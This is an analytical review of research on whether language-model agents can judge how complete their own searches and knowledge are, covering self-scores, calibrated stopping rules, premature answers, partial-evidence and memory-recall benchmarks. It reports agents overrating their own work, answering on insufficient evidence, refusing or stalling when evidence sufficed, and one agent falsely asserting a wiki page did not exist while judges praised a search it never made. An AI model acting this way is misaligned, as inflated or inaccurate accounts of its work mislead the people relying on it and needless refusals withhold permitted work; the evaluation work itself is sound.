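The average self-score was 7.43 without the true description and 6.75 with it. If the score given with the true description is more accurate, the agent overrated its descriptions by about 0.7 points out of 10. An error in this direction is to be expected, because a critic can't lower a score for gaps it hasn't detected.

Some evidence supports treating the informed score as the better one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that judge models agree better with human verdicts when given a reference, whether they are comparing two answers or scoring one. But a reference can also mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that on FRANK, a collection of news summaries, a judge given a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither,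 because the reference led it to mark correct sentences as errors. An exploratory test on questions with one correct answer had a different result, and the paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it gives one of many.

Zuin's tables contain some knowledge with one right answer, such as a column's data type, and some with many sensible answers, such as which variables are useful. The informed critic may have marked down good advice because it differed from the advice in the true description. If so, the agent's real overestimate was smaller than 0.7.

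### Testing the claim of a strong correlation

Zuin and colleagues describe the self-scores in their abstract as "strongly correlating with external literature critic scores", but the correlations in their table are more mixed. The last column below converts each rho into the share of random pairs that both scores rank in the same order, again assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Self-score compared with | Source of the grade | Spearman's rho | Pairs in the same order |
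|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-score | The agent's critic, shown the true description | 0.73 | 77% |
| Faithfulness | A language model as judge | 0.50 | 67% |
| Coherence | A language model as judge | 0.35 | 62% |
| METEOR | A word-matching formula | 0.26 | 59% |

Only one of the correlations, 0.73, is strong by the usual standards. Both of the scores it compares came from the same model rather than one coming from an external critic. The model scored the same text with nearly the same instructions, so common-method variance may account for part of the correlation. In the results section, the researchers describe this figure more carefully, as evidence that the agent's evaluation "partly maintains its relative ranking" once it sees the true description.

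The self-score correlates weakly to moderately with the grades that didn't come from the critic. The correlation is highest when the critic is the grader, lower when the grader is a language model with other instructions, and lowest when it is METEOR, which is a formula. Common-method variance would produce this pattern. METEOR is also a crude measure that can give a good paraphrase a low score, which may explain part of the decline. However, METEOR and graded coherence correlate at 0.77, so METEOR evidently measures something that also affects a language model's grades, and the self-score tracks it poorly.

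### Partial correlations from the published table

The true description gave the informed critic information that the agent lacked. A partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related when a third is held fixed, can show how much this information mattered. Here, it shows whether descriptions with higher self-scores tend to be more faithful when the informed score is the same.

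For scores x and y with z held fixed, the formula is

r(xy·z) = (r_xy - r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 - r_xz²)(1 - r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and likewise for the other pairs. The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that x and y would have if z accounted for all of it. Zuin and colleagues don't report partial correlations, but their table contains everything the formula needs. Let x be the self-score, y faithfulness and z the informed self-score:

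(0.498 - 0.729 × 0.665) / √((1 - 0.729²)(1 - 0.665²)) = 0.013 / 0.511 = 0.03

Swapping the two self-scores, so that the uninformed one is held fixed, gives

(0.665 - 0.729 × 0.498) / √((1 - 0.729²)(1 - 0.498²)) = 0.302 / 0.594 = 0.51

The same calculation works for the other two grades.

| Grade | Self-score, with the informed score held fixed | Informed score, with the self-score held fixed |
|---|---|---|
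| Faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Once the informed score is known, the self-score adds almost no information about faithfulness. With 864 runs, sampling error alone is about 0.07 either way, so 0.03 can't be distinguished from zero. The informed score still adds a good deal when the self-score is already known. Reading the true description improved the critic's judgement by giving it information that it had not gained from reflecting on its own text.

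The self-score can still be useful to someone without a reference. That person has no informed score to hold fixed, so the relevant figure is the plain correlation of 0.50. The partial correlation only suggests that this 0.50 comes from things the informed critic could also detect.

Even that reading needs care, because a bias shared by both self-scores can lower the first figure. Suppose the critic gives extra points for a tidy style, and two descriptions have the same informed score. The one with the higher self-score is then more likely to have gained points for style, so its substance is probably weaker. The first figure could therefore be near zero even if the self-score contains some real information of its own.

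On the other hand, the 0.51 could be too high. The informed critic and the faithfulness grader are both language models reading the same true description, and they may misread it in the same ways. METEOR doesn't have this problem, and against METEOR the informed critic has hardly any advantage (0.13 compared with 0.09). Either METEOR is too crude to detect what the critic learned from the true description, or part of the critic's advantage under the faithfulness grader came from tendencies the two models share. The published correlations fit both explanations.

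The correlation between the two self-scores falls only from 0.73 to 0.61 when faithfulness is held fixed, and to 0.62 when all three outside grades are held fixed. Most of the agreement between the self-scores is therefore unrelated to what the outside grades measured. It could come from shared bias or from real completeness, which none of those grades was designed to capture. A count of the correct facts in each description, made by people or by a different model, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

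### Whether the self-score ended the run

If an agent stops once its own score is high enough, its final scores are hard to interpret. In Zuin and colleagues' formal description of their method, the process ends when a reward reaches a minimum ε, "the minimum score for a suitable table description". They don't give a value for ε, and they say the components of the formal description "are not explicitly modeled in the agent framework". The reward is most likely the self-score, and the threshold may be 8, since scores below 8 trigger a request for suggestions. The paper doesn't specify the actual stopping rule, but the code and prompts, which the team released for non-commercial use, should show it.

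In companies where employees were less willing to share, the final self-score averaged 6.79, so many of those runs must have ended below 8. If 8 was the threshold, runs could also end without reaching it.

A stopping rule would make final scores bunch at or just above the threshold, and this narrower range would tend to lower their correlations with every other grade. The 0.50 correlation for faithfulness might then understate how well the agent could rank descriptions it had stopped working on at arbitrary points.

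The stopping rule would also inflate the final scores. If the agent stops at its first 8 and its scores vary randomly by a point, it will often stop on a score that is too high by chance. A second scoring of the same text would then be lower on average, even without new information. This could explain some of the drop from 7.43 to 6.75. Scoring the final descriptions again without the true description would have shown how much.

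### Easy and hard companies in one pool

The self-score was higher when the knowledge was easier to find. It averaged 8.07 in companies where employees shared readily, compared with 6.79 in the others. It also rose from 6.79 in companies without informal contacts to 7.84 in those with the most. This is some evidence in favour of the self-score, since the agent had no direct way of knowing how far the knowledge had spread.

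It also makes the correlations harder to interpret, because they seem to pool all 864 runs. Some of the correlation with faithfulness may come from differences between companies where the knowledge was widespread and companies where it was scarce. A firm with a single culture of sharing would need to know the correlation among companies like itself, which the researchers don't report.

At times they also treat the self-score as if it had already been shown to be accurate. They conclude that the method works regardless of company size because the score stays fairly stable, at 7.57 with 20 employees and 7.13 with 200. But the score could also stay stable if the agent overrated itself more in large companies.

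### How far the result carries over

All the figures come from GPT-4o mini, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so they don't show whether a stronger model would judge its own descriptions more accurately. The researchers name no other model for any part of the simulation, so the same one probably wrote the true descriptions, played the employees, conducted the interviews and did the grading.

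This could make the task easier than it would be in a real company, where tables have columns whose names mean nothing to an outsider. A model inventing a mining table draws on the same associations as a model guessing what a column called "ore grade" contains, so they will often agree without any interview.

Consistent with this suspicion, whether the agent reached patient zero had almost no correlation with faithfulness (-0.06), even though Zuin and colleagues note that the task becomes trivial once it does. The agent reached patient zero in about 30% of runs. They see the weak correlation as a strength, because the agent could evidently piece the knowledge together from people who each knew only part of it. But many columns may instead have been guessable. The agent also reached patient zero more often in companies where employees shared less (38% of runs compared with 22%), so the difficulty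 of those companies may have offset the benefit of finding an expert.

Zuin and colleagues report no human check of their simulated employees or their grades, but more recent simulations of interviews include such checks. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), experts rated excerpts from 50 human and 50 simulated interviews. They rated the simulated participants about as realistic as the human ones (3.51 and 3.34 on average, not a significant difference), and they could mostly tell how much knowledge each simulated participant was meant to have. *SparkMe* (2026) tests a model that grades how well an interview has covered its topics. Three people scored the same 100 sets of interview notes, and the model's grades had moderate to high agreement with theirs.

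Nobody appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) cites the study, but its models infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions instead of asking experts for it. Zuin and colleagues are all affiliated with a company called Kunumi, where they were introducing their agent to interview real employees. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

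The nearest test with a hidden truth is *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models interviewed a simulated client about a website. The client, played by GPT-5.1, opened with a vague request and revealed further requirements only when asked suitable questions. Its behaviour agreed substantially with that of real users in 33 recorded interviews (a kappa of 0.73). The interviewing models did not score themselves, but they decided when to end the conversation, which implies some judgement that they had asked enough.

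The best model uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. The models often asked their effective questions late in the conversation, so stopping early meant missing requirements. Prompting the models to reason step by step shortened the interviews but did not reliably help them uncover more requirements.

These results differ greatly from those on the data tables, most likely because Zuin's agent could see every column's name and which columns it hadn't yet asked about. The models in Jin and colleagues' test had to think of the missing items themselves. They did moderately well at finding out how the client wanted the website to behave and what it should contain, but uncovered almost none of the client's wishes about its visual style.

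## Search tasks in which the full answer is known to the grader

Search agents, like the interviewing models in Jin and colleagues' test, must think of the missing items themselves. An agent that misses many items might still estimate fairly well how much it has missed. Testing this requires search tasks with a known total. Kim and colleagues created such tasks for their benchmark, SeekerGym (April 2026), by hiding articles and treating the passages of each article as the full answer. The agent's completeness self-score is its estimate of the fraction of the passages it has found so far.

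### Finding the passages of a hidden article

The benchmark contains 120 Wikipedia articles (eight on each of 15 topics, such as mammals and video games) and 80 survey papers on machine learning. The Wikipedia articles average 46 passages, and the surveys average 103. The agent starts with only the article's abstract and can write up to ten search queries in each of ten rounds. A program represents each query and hidden passage as a list of numbers and returns every passage whose similarity to the query is above 0.65.

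For example, a query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12, a sports car, returned one passage, with a similarity of 0.697. A threshold of 0.70 would have excluded it, so an agent's measured completeness depends partly on the threshold.

The agents missed most of the material. gpt-oss-20b found the most on Wikipedia, 42.5% of the passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash found the most on the surveys, 29.2%. Knowing where the gaps are helps an agent to search as well as to score itself. Agents found more when Kim and colleagues showed them the article's structure with the missing passages marked. Qwen3-235B, for instance, went from 41.0% to 57.6% on Wikipedia.

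Completeness on Wikipedia depended far more on the article (71% of the variance) than on the model (2.4%). To be useful, a self-score would therefore have to be higher for easy articles than for hard ones.

### How well the models estimated the share they had

To test the self-scores, Kim and colleagues drew random sets of passages from each article instead of using the sets that agents had found. They asked six models what fraction of the article's passages each set contained, using 595 sets from Wikipedia and 578 from the surveys. All the models judged the same sets, so a model that searched well had no advantage. The true fractions were spread from almost 0 to 1. The prompt contained the topic, the abstract, the collected passages with their section names, and the number of passages.

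Four of the six models had a negative R-squared on both collections, so their raw estimates were worse than guessing the mean.

| Model | R-squared, Wikipedia | R-squared, surveys |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | -0.13 | -0.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | -0.38 | -0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.53 | -0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -1.55 | -1.41 |

These figures are easier to interpret as typical errors. If the true fractions are evenly spread between 0 and 1, guessing the mean gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.29. On Wikipedia, the error would then be about 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b, the best model, and 0.46 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

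All six models tended to overestimate how much of the article the set contained when it contained almost none. This could be because an estimate can't fall far below a true value near zero, but the models would also overestimate if they were unaware of what was missing.

Elsewhere on the scale the models had different biases:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave nearly complete scores to sets that contained very little of the article.
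- GPT-4o mini rarely gave a nearly complete score, even when almost nothing was missing.
- Qwen3-235B overestimated sets of middling completeness but recognised nearly complete ones.
- The two gpt-oss models stayed closest to the true fractions.

If a model's estimates are too high in the middle of the scale but still rise with the true fraction, a user with graded cases could correct them. No correction can distinguish a nearly empty set from a nearly full one if the model gives both 0.95. The negative R-squared values don't show how well these four models ordered the sets, and Kim and colleagues don't report rank correlations, which would.

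Guessing the mean is also a weak baseline. The prompt included the number of passages collected, and half of the Wikipedia articles have between 39 and 54 passages, with a median of 46. Someone who knew the median could divide the number collected by 46, which would probably have given better estimates than all six models. When the true fraction is 0.50, this rule would estimate 0.59 for an article with 54 passages and 0.42 for one with 39.

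The models didn't know the typical length, but anyone with enough graded cases to calibrate a model's estimates would know it. The rule would be useless on the open web, where subjects have no typical number of passages.

### Turning an estimate into a guaranteed range

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to add a margin of error to the estimates. The method needs graded cases, but it makes no assumption about how good the model is. They applied it with a target of 90%, in four steps:

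1. Set aside some of the graded cases for calibration. For Wikipedia, this was 297 sets of passages, which left 298 for testing.
2. Ask the model for its estimate ĉ of each calibration set, and record the size of the error, |c - ĉ|, where c is the true fraction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 297 cases, this is the 269th smallest error. Call it q̂, the half-width.
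4. For each new case, report the range from ĉ - q̂ to ĉ + q̂.

If a new case comes from the same process as the 297 graded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 298 errors. The chance that it falls in the first 269 places is 269/298, or 90.3%, so the range contains the true fraction at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the range is wider.

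The argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the graded ones, meaning that shuffling it in among them would not change the probabilities. A half-width calculated from encyclopedia articles therefore carries no guarantee for legal filings or a company's internal documents.

| Model | Half-width, Wikipedia | Half-width, surveys | Lower end of the range for an estimate of 100%, Wikipedia |
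|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.37 | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.48 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.72 | 26% |

When gpt-oss-120b estimates that it has the whole article, the certified range for how much it actually has is 62% to 100%. When it estimates 50%, the range is 12% to 88%. When Gemini 2.0 Flash estimates 100%, the range is 26% to 100%.

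Because the true fractions were spread almost evenly, answering "half" every time would be wrong by at most 0.45 in about 90% of cases. This constant guess would therefore have a half-width of about 0.45, and only gpt-oss-120b has a smaller one.

### Whether the ranges can tell an agent when to stop

Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop when the lower end of its range, ĉ - q̂, reaches a target chosen by the user. They conclude that estimates calibrated this way produce "usable stopping signals". This may be right for the best model and a low target. But an estimate can't exceed 100%, so a user who wants 80% completeness would never get a signal to stop, even from gpt-oss-120b. With a target of 60%, gpt-oss-120b would have to estimate at least 98% completeness before stopping.

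A range with only a lower limit could be tighter, because someone deciding whether to stop searching cares only about overestimates. The half-width allows for errors in both directions. The same method can rank the signed errors, ĉ - c, and subtract from each estimate the error that 90% of cases do not exceed. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the margin for gpt-oss-120b would shrink from 0.38 to about 0.29, and an estimate of 100% would have a lower limit of about 71%. The change would help little with a model whose large errors are nearly all overestimates, which seems to be true of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

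The 90% guarantee also applies to all cases together, but a stopping rule acts only on the high estimates. If 40 of the 298 test sets get estimates high enough to stop the search, most of the about 30 misses that the guarantee allows could be among those 40. An agent that checks its estimate after every round also has up to ten chances to stop on an estimate that happens to be too high.

Kim and colleagues haven't tried the rule during a live search, and they say it is an open question whether their calibration carries over. A random set of passages has gaps everywhere, so the text around a gap often contains clues to what is missing. A real agent's gaps are in what it didn't search for, and these may leave fewer clues. If so, real agents would overestimate their completeness more than the models in this test did, and the half-widths would be too small.

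All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers chose the smaller commercial ones to limit costs. The model with the best R-squared is from the same family as gpt-oss-20b and much larger, which is a reason to expect some improvement with scale. But Qwen3-235B is larger still and did worse than guessing the mean.

### Answering before the evidence suffices

Agents don't usually report how complete they think their knowledge is, but by answering they show that they consider their evidence sufficient. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared when agents answered with the quality of the evidence they had by then. It covers 28,493 attempts at questions from seven question-answering datasets. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B with a plain prompt, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents that had learned to search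 through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

GPT-4.1-mini labelled each set of search results as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient. Evidence counted as good if it was both clear and sufficient. The labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.73). An agent was overconfident if it answered without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it found good evidence but never answered.

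| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained agents, average | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1 (one of the trained agents) | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Training reduced premature answers, but the agent that gave the fewest also failed most often to answer when it had good evidence. The trained agents' rate of premature answers is uncertain because Shao and colleagues give a different figure in an appendix, 76.5% of attempts, and don't explain the difference.

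The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered early, with results that were neither clear nor sufficient. Accuracy may have been low even with good evidence partly because of how the grader applied the labels. It checked whether the results answered the agent's latest query, which can be only one step towards answering the user's question. An agent that has found a film's director, for example, may still need to find out where the director was born. The grader may therefore have labelled evidence as sufficient too soon, in which case the true rate of premature answers was higher than the measured rate.

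Shao and colleagues also examined the steps in which agents assessed what they knew, usually to identify a gap. The retrieved text supported few of these assessments. The highest share was 28%, for the untrained model with examples. The standard was strict, however, because a step with no factual claim counted as unsupported.

These agents are all small by 2026 standards, but newer agents also stop too early in other kinds of work. *DoGBench* includes an audit of 1,267 documentation changes by agents including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 30.1% of the changes, the agent edited the first plausible page and overlooked others that needed updating.

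### Judging results useless and searching on

An agent may answer too early because it misjudges its evidence, or because it judges the evidence correctly but ignores that judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two causes for the opposite decision, when to give up on a source that has stopped working. The study covers seven agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

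Each question had its own set of paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions to search and answer. In some runs, the researchers replaced the search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions, for either the whole run or part of it. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that recording the judgement would not influence the agent.

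The judgements were accurate. When the source was failing, every model whose judgements were recorded called 97% to 100% of the results useless. Most of the models also recognised useful paragraphs, so they weren't rejecting everything. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. The others usually searched until they ran out of actions.

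Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it got 114 right, because it could often answer from memory.

Agents might also stop simply because time has passed. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of history of the same length. In the first, the agent had judged every result useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that responded to repeated failure would answer more often after the first kind. The four open models without extra instructions answered slightly less often, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of this difference is reasonable, since an agent with a useful result has something to base an answer on. But in a separate statistical model that allowed for earlier useful results, agents still did not answer more often as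 useless results accumulated.

Instructions changed when the agents stopped, but mostly not why they stopped. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the three smallest models tended to answer on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, these models tended to answer on the sixteenth, searched a failing source about twice as often, and succeeded no more often. Showing them a running count of the searches they had judged useless didn't make them stop based on that count either. By contrast, when the researchers let the larger Qwen3-32B reason at length before acting, it answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a failing source, but it also often answered before a temporarily broken source had recovered.

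Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without prompting. It still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless. The researchers tested it on only 100 questions.

Taking the decision away from the model worked. After five consecutive useless judgements, the program running the agent removed every option except answering. Average success, including runs in which the source worked or recovered, rose for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50.1% to 59.8%. A limit of five suited these tests because any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the rule can force an answer too soon.

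The same agent can answer too early on some questions and search without stopping on others. On questions with a failing source, Search-R1, which was in both studies, answered from memory after one or two searches 27% of the time and searched to the end 45% of the time. So whether an agent keeps searching is poor evidence of its own estimate of how complete its information is.

Developers who use completeness self-scores should probably have a program enforce any threshold, because an agent that ignores a displayed count of useless results may well ignore a displayed self-score. But the rule that Zhang and colleagues enforced relied on judgements that were almost always right. A model can tell whether a paragraph helps with a question by reading both. Estimating completeness is harder because the model can't read the passages it hasn't found. If self-scores are as poor as most of the estimates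 Kim and colleagues collected, enforcing a threshold would mainly enforce the model's errors.

### Gaps that searching cannot close

Some information is missing because the agent isn't allowed to see it. For example, a company may give an agent access to the main documents of a planned acquisition but withhold legal advice about it. Neither further searching nor estimating the total from overlapping searches will reveal the gap. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models report such gaps.

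The benchmark has 72 invented tasks about acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each has six documents, and in 58 of the tasks the agent isn't allowed to read a document that matters. In one task, the agent must say whether a purchase should proceed given a company's liabilities. The visible documents support proceeding with caution, but a restricted memo describes an uninsured liability that should block the deal.

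Tallam counts an answer as unsafe if it looks complete but material evidence is missing and the answer does not correctly report the gap. A scripted program that answered from the visible documents without mentioning restrictions gave unsafe answers on every incomplete task. A second program gave answers of the same quality but added a notice of the gap, and none of its answers were unsafe. The quality of an answer relative to the visible documents therefore does not indicate whether a reader will think it is complete.

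The language models did much better than the silent program. On the acquisition tasks, Claude Haiku gave unsafe answers in 28.6% of the incomplete cases (6 of 21) and GPT-4o in 4.8% (1 of 21). Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B gave none. No model gave an unsafe answer on the compliance tasks. The three Claude models also gave none on the security tasks, but Haiku refused 21.4% of the time when a partial answer would have been acceptable.

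A model could recognise that evidence was missing and still describe it poorly. Tallam graded each report from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the missing evidence and the affected claims. On the acquisition tasks, neither Opus nor Llama gave an unsafe answer, but Opus scored 0.74 and Llama 0.35.

These results are encouraging, but the task is easier than it sounds. In the acquisition example, one of the visible documents states that it excludes restricted internal material, so a model that reads it doesn't have to infer that a gap exists. The results therefore support telling agents explicitly about access limits, but they don't show that a model would notice an unannounced gap. Tallam calls the comparison between companies' models preliminary because the models didn't all run under the same conditions.

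### Claiming that something does not exist

An agent with full access can still report that a document doesn't exist when it has only failed to find it. Such a report implies that the agent checked every place the document could be. Gupta and colleagues raised this problem for agents deciding when to stop searching, and it also affects anyone who reads the final answer.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in an invented company with 72 people and 22,530 recorded events. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on a particular day in Confluence, the company's internal wiki. It answered no, and cited a meeting record and a different wiki page as evidence. The page did exist, but the log of the agent's actions shows that it never opened it.

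Flynt then gave the question and the agent's answer to two other models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, without the correct answer or the log. They scored the answer 0.9 and 0.85, but its true score was 0. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that day, although it could not see what the agent had checked. Such a judge cannot tell whether a fluent account of a thorough search is true, and neither could a person reading the agent's own report of how complete its search was.

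This is a single case chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake. Flynt also tested the agent on 39 questions about whether an expected event or document existed. The agent averaged 0.36 with search tools and 0.49 without access to the company's records. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but access to the records didn't make the agent reliable on this kind of question.

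Flynt grades these questions by comparing the agent's log with a list of places that a careful search should cover. In the wiki case, the list had eleven entries. A judge with only the log could have seen that the agent never opened the page, but would have had no reason to think it should have.

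## Whether models know how much they know from memory

Unlike a search agent, a model that answers from memory leaves no log of where it looked. Outsiders also rarely know exactly what it learned in training, so they can't count what it failed to recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on material they had invented.

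### Recalling every entry in an invented diary

The training data included diaries by fictitious people. Each person had one to eight entries, and each entry contained one to eight facts that a program picked at random, such as "Weather: Sunny". Each entry was a separate document, under a heading with the person's name and the entry's number. The researchers then asked the model to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer got credit only if it included every entry, invented none and contained no errors.

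For 90% of the people, the training data also included this request with its correct answer, which trained the models on the task. The test covered people whose entries appeared only separately in the training data.

Prato and colleagues tested three families of open models: OPT (7 million to 2.7 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion) and Flan-T5 (about 80 million to 2.8 billion). They used between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists. In all three families, small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones tended to recall the right number. The model size at which recall improved varied a lot. With 8,000 diarists, the larger OPT and Pythia models tended to recall the right number, but no Flan-T5 model did. Flan-T5 improved only at 783 million parameters and above, and only on the largest collections the researchers gave it.

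They also retrained one small model from each family from scratch, to see whether its earlier training on ordinary text had helped. These are the shares of correct answers with 32,000 diarists:

| Model | With earlier training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 13.1% | 12.1% |

Earlier training helped OPT and badly hurt Pythia, which the researchers can't fully explain. The Flan-T5 models scored close to 12.5%, which is what a model would get by guessing if it remembered every entry perfectly but stopped after a random number from one to eight. Their errors do seem to have come from stopping at the wrong point, because all the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect when the researchers merged each person's entries into a single training document.

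Accuracy was about the same for diaries with eight entries as for diaries with one, even though a longer answer has more chances for a mistake.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a topic. This describes the behaviour reasonably well, but the models never had to state an amount. They could have succeeded by going from each entry to the next and recognising the last one. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, OPT and Pythia models continued with the third and fourth. When the answer started with the last entry followed by the first, the models continued with the second and third but later skipped some entries. These results fit moving from entry to entry at least as well as they fit a stored total, and a model that works this way might still be poor at estimating how complete its knowledge is.

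The test also measures recall only against what the model learned. If Tom had written eight entries and only the first three were in the training data, a model that recalled those three would get a perfect score, and nothing in its training data would indicate that the other five existed.

Prato and colleagues distinguish knowing how much one knows about a topic from understanding it. The entries in their diaries are random combinations of facts, so a model can list them all without understanding anything about Tom. The researchers also leave open whether models can judge how much they know about subjects from ordinary training, where the facts may come from far more than eight documents. Their models needed so much training on the diaries that they overfitted to the task, and the researchers didn't check whether the models kept their other abilities.

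### Self-Known and Self-Unknown

Models that write about real people face a different test in Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*. The researchers asked models for biographies, split each biography into single claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then asked the model that had written a claim whether it was true. Two scores summarise its judgements:

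- **Self-Known (SK)** is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
- **Self-Unknown (SU)** is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

A model with an SK of 0.9 and an SU of 0.2 accepts 90% of its true claims but catches only 20% of its false ones. Tu and colleagues link the two scores to factuality, the share of all the claims that are supported (accuracy, in the terms used here):

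factuality = (1 - SU) / (2 - SU - SK)

With an SK of 0.9 and an SU of 0.2, this gives 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The formula comes from an equation in which σ stands for factuality:

σ = SK × σ + (1 - SU) × (1 - σ)

The right-hand side is the share of all claims that the model accepts, true and false together. The equation therefore assumes that the model accepts the same share of claims as are actually true. Subtracting SK × σ from both sides gives (1 - SK) × σ = (1 - SU) × (1 - σ), which means that the true claims the model rejects are exactly as numerous as the false claims it accepts. Solving for σ gives the published formula, so the formula does follow from this assumption. With 900 claims, the example works out like this:

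| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 100 | 900 |

The 80 true claims that the model rejects balance the 80 false ones that it accepts, and 800/900 is 0.89. But the two kinds of mistake need not balance. Suppose the same model, with the same SK and SU, wrote 450 true claims and 450 false ones. It would accept 405 of the true claims and 360 of the false ones, or 85% of the total. The formula would still give 89%, although only 50% of the claims would be true.

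The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. A model that accepts every claim has an SK of 1 and an SU of 0, which gives a factuality of 100%. For a perfect judge, with an SK and an SU of 1, the formula is 0/0, which is undefined. Tu and colleagues warn that an SK of 1 and an SU of 0 don't guarantee a text without errors, and that the formula fails if the model is overconfident. This is a serious restriction, because overconfidence is the main thing people need to rule out before relying on a model's judgement.

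The formula also still needs a reference. To calculate SK and SU, someone must mark each claim as supported or unsupported, and anyone who has those marks can count the supported claims directly. Without those marks, a user knows only what share of the claims the model accepts.

For 183 ChatGPT biographies that people had marked, the formula's estimates were close to the true factuality, so ChatGPT's two kinds of mistake roughly balanced. That balance depended on how the researchers worded the question. They tried asking directly whether a claim was true, turning the claim into a question with a proposed answer, and adding the option "None of the above" to that question. The extra option led ChatGPT to reject many more true claims but hardly any more false ones, which makes this version worse for finding errors than the one without the option. Tu and colleagues take the extra rejections as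 a sign that ChatGPT was reconsidering claims it wasn't sure of, and they used this version from then on.

They then ran the test on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and three open or smaller commercial models, using a program to check the facts. They found that even the strongest models had an average Self-Known score of only around 50%. Unsupported claims were more common in the later parts of a biography than at the beginning, but in several of the models the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores barely changed, so these models were no better at catching errors where errors were more common.

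Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages to write from reduced the number of errors. It also lowered SK, probably because the models were judging from memory and didn't recognise facts from the passages. A self-assessment from memory can therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy when a text draws on documents.

SK and SU cover only the claims that a model wrote. If a biography of Marie Curie contains only her correct date of birth, its factuality is 100%, and neither score reflects the missing Nobel Prizes. Claude 3 Opus declined to write about 42% of the people and averaged 41 claims for each of the others, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 30% and averaged 67.5. Tu and colleagues discarded the refusals before grading, and they acknowledge that a fuller assessment would also penalise omissions.

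### Testing a model on its own explanation

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tests models on questions they wrote themselves. A model explains a concept as thoroughly as it can, writes multiple-choice questions based on the explanation, and later answers them without seeing the explanation. The study used 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, with 20 questions per concept, including reworded versions. It tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

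Accuracy on these home-made questions correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro (r = 0.361, p = 0.003). Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could rank models without an external benchmark. With a correlation of this size, it would order about 62% of random pairs of models correctly, if the scores follow a bell curve.

The correlation (r = 0.361, p = 0.003) is also unlikely to have been calculated across models alone. With only five data points, an r of 0.361 would have a p-value of about 0.55. Getting a p-value of 0.003 with that r requires roughly 65 points, which is close to the 70 combinations of five models and 14 subjects. The correlation therefore probably mixes differences between models with differences between subjects, and it doesn't show how well a model's score on a single concept predicts what it knows about that concept.

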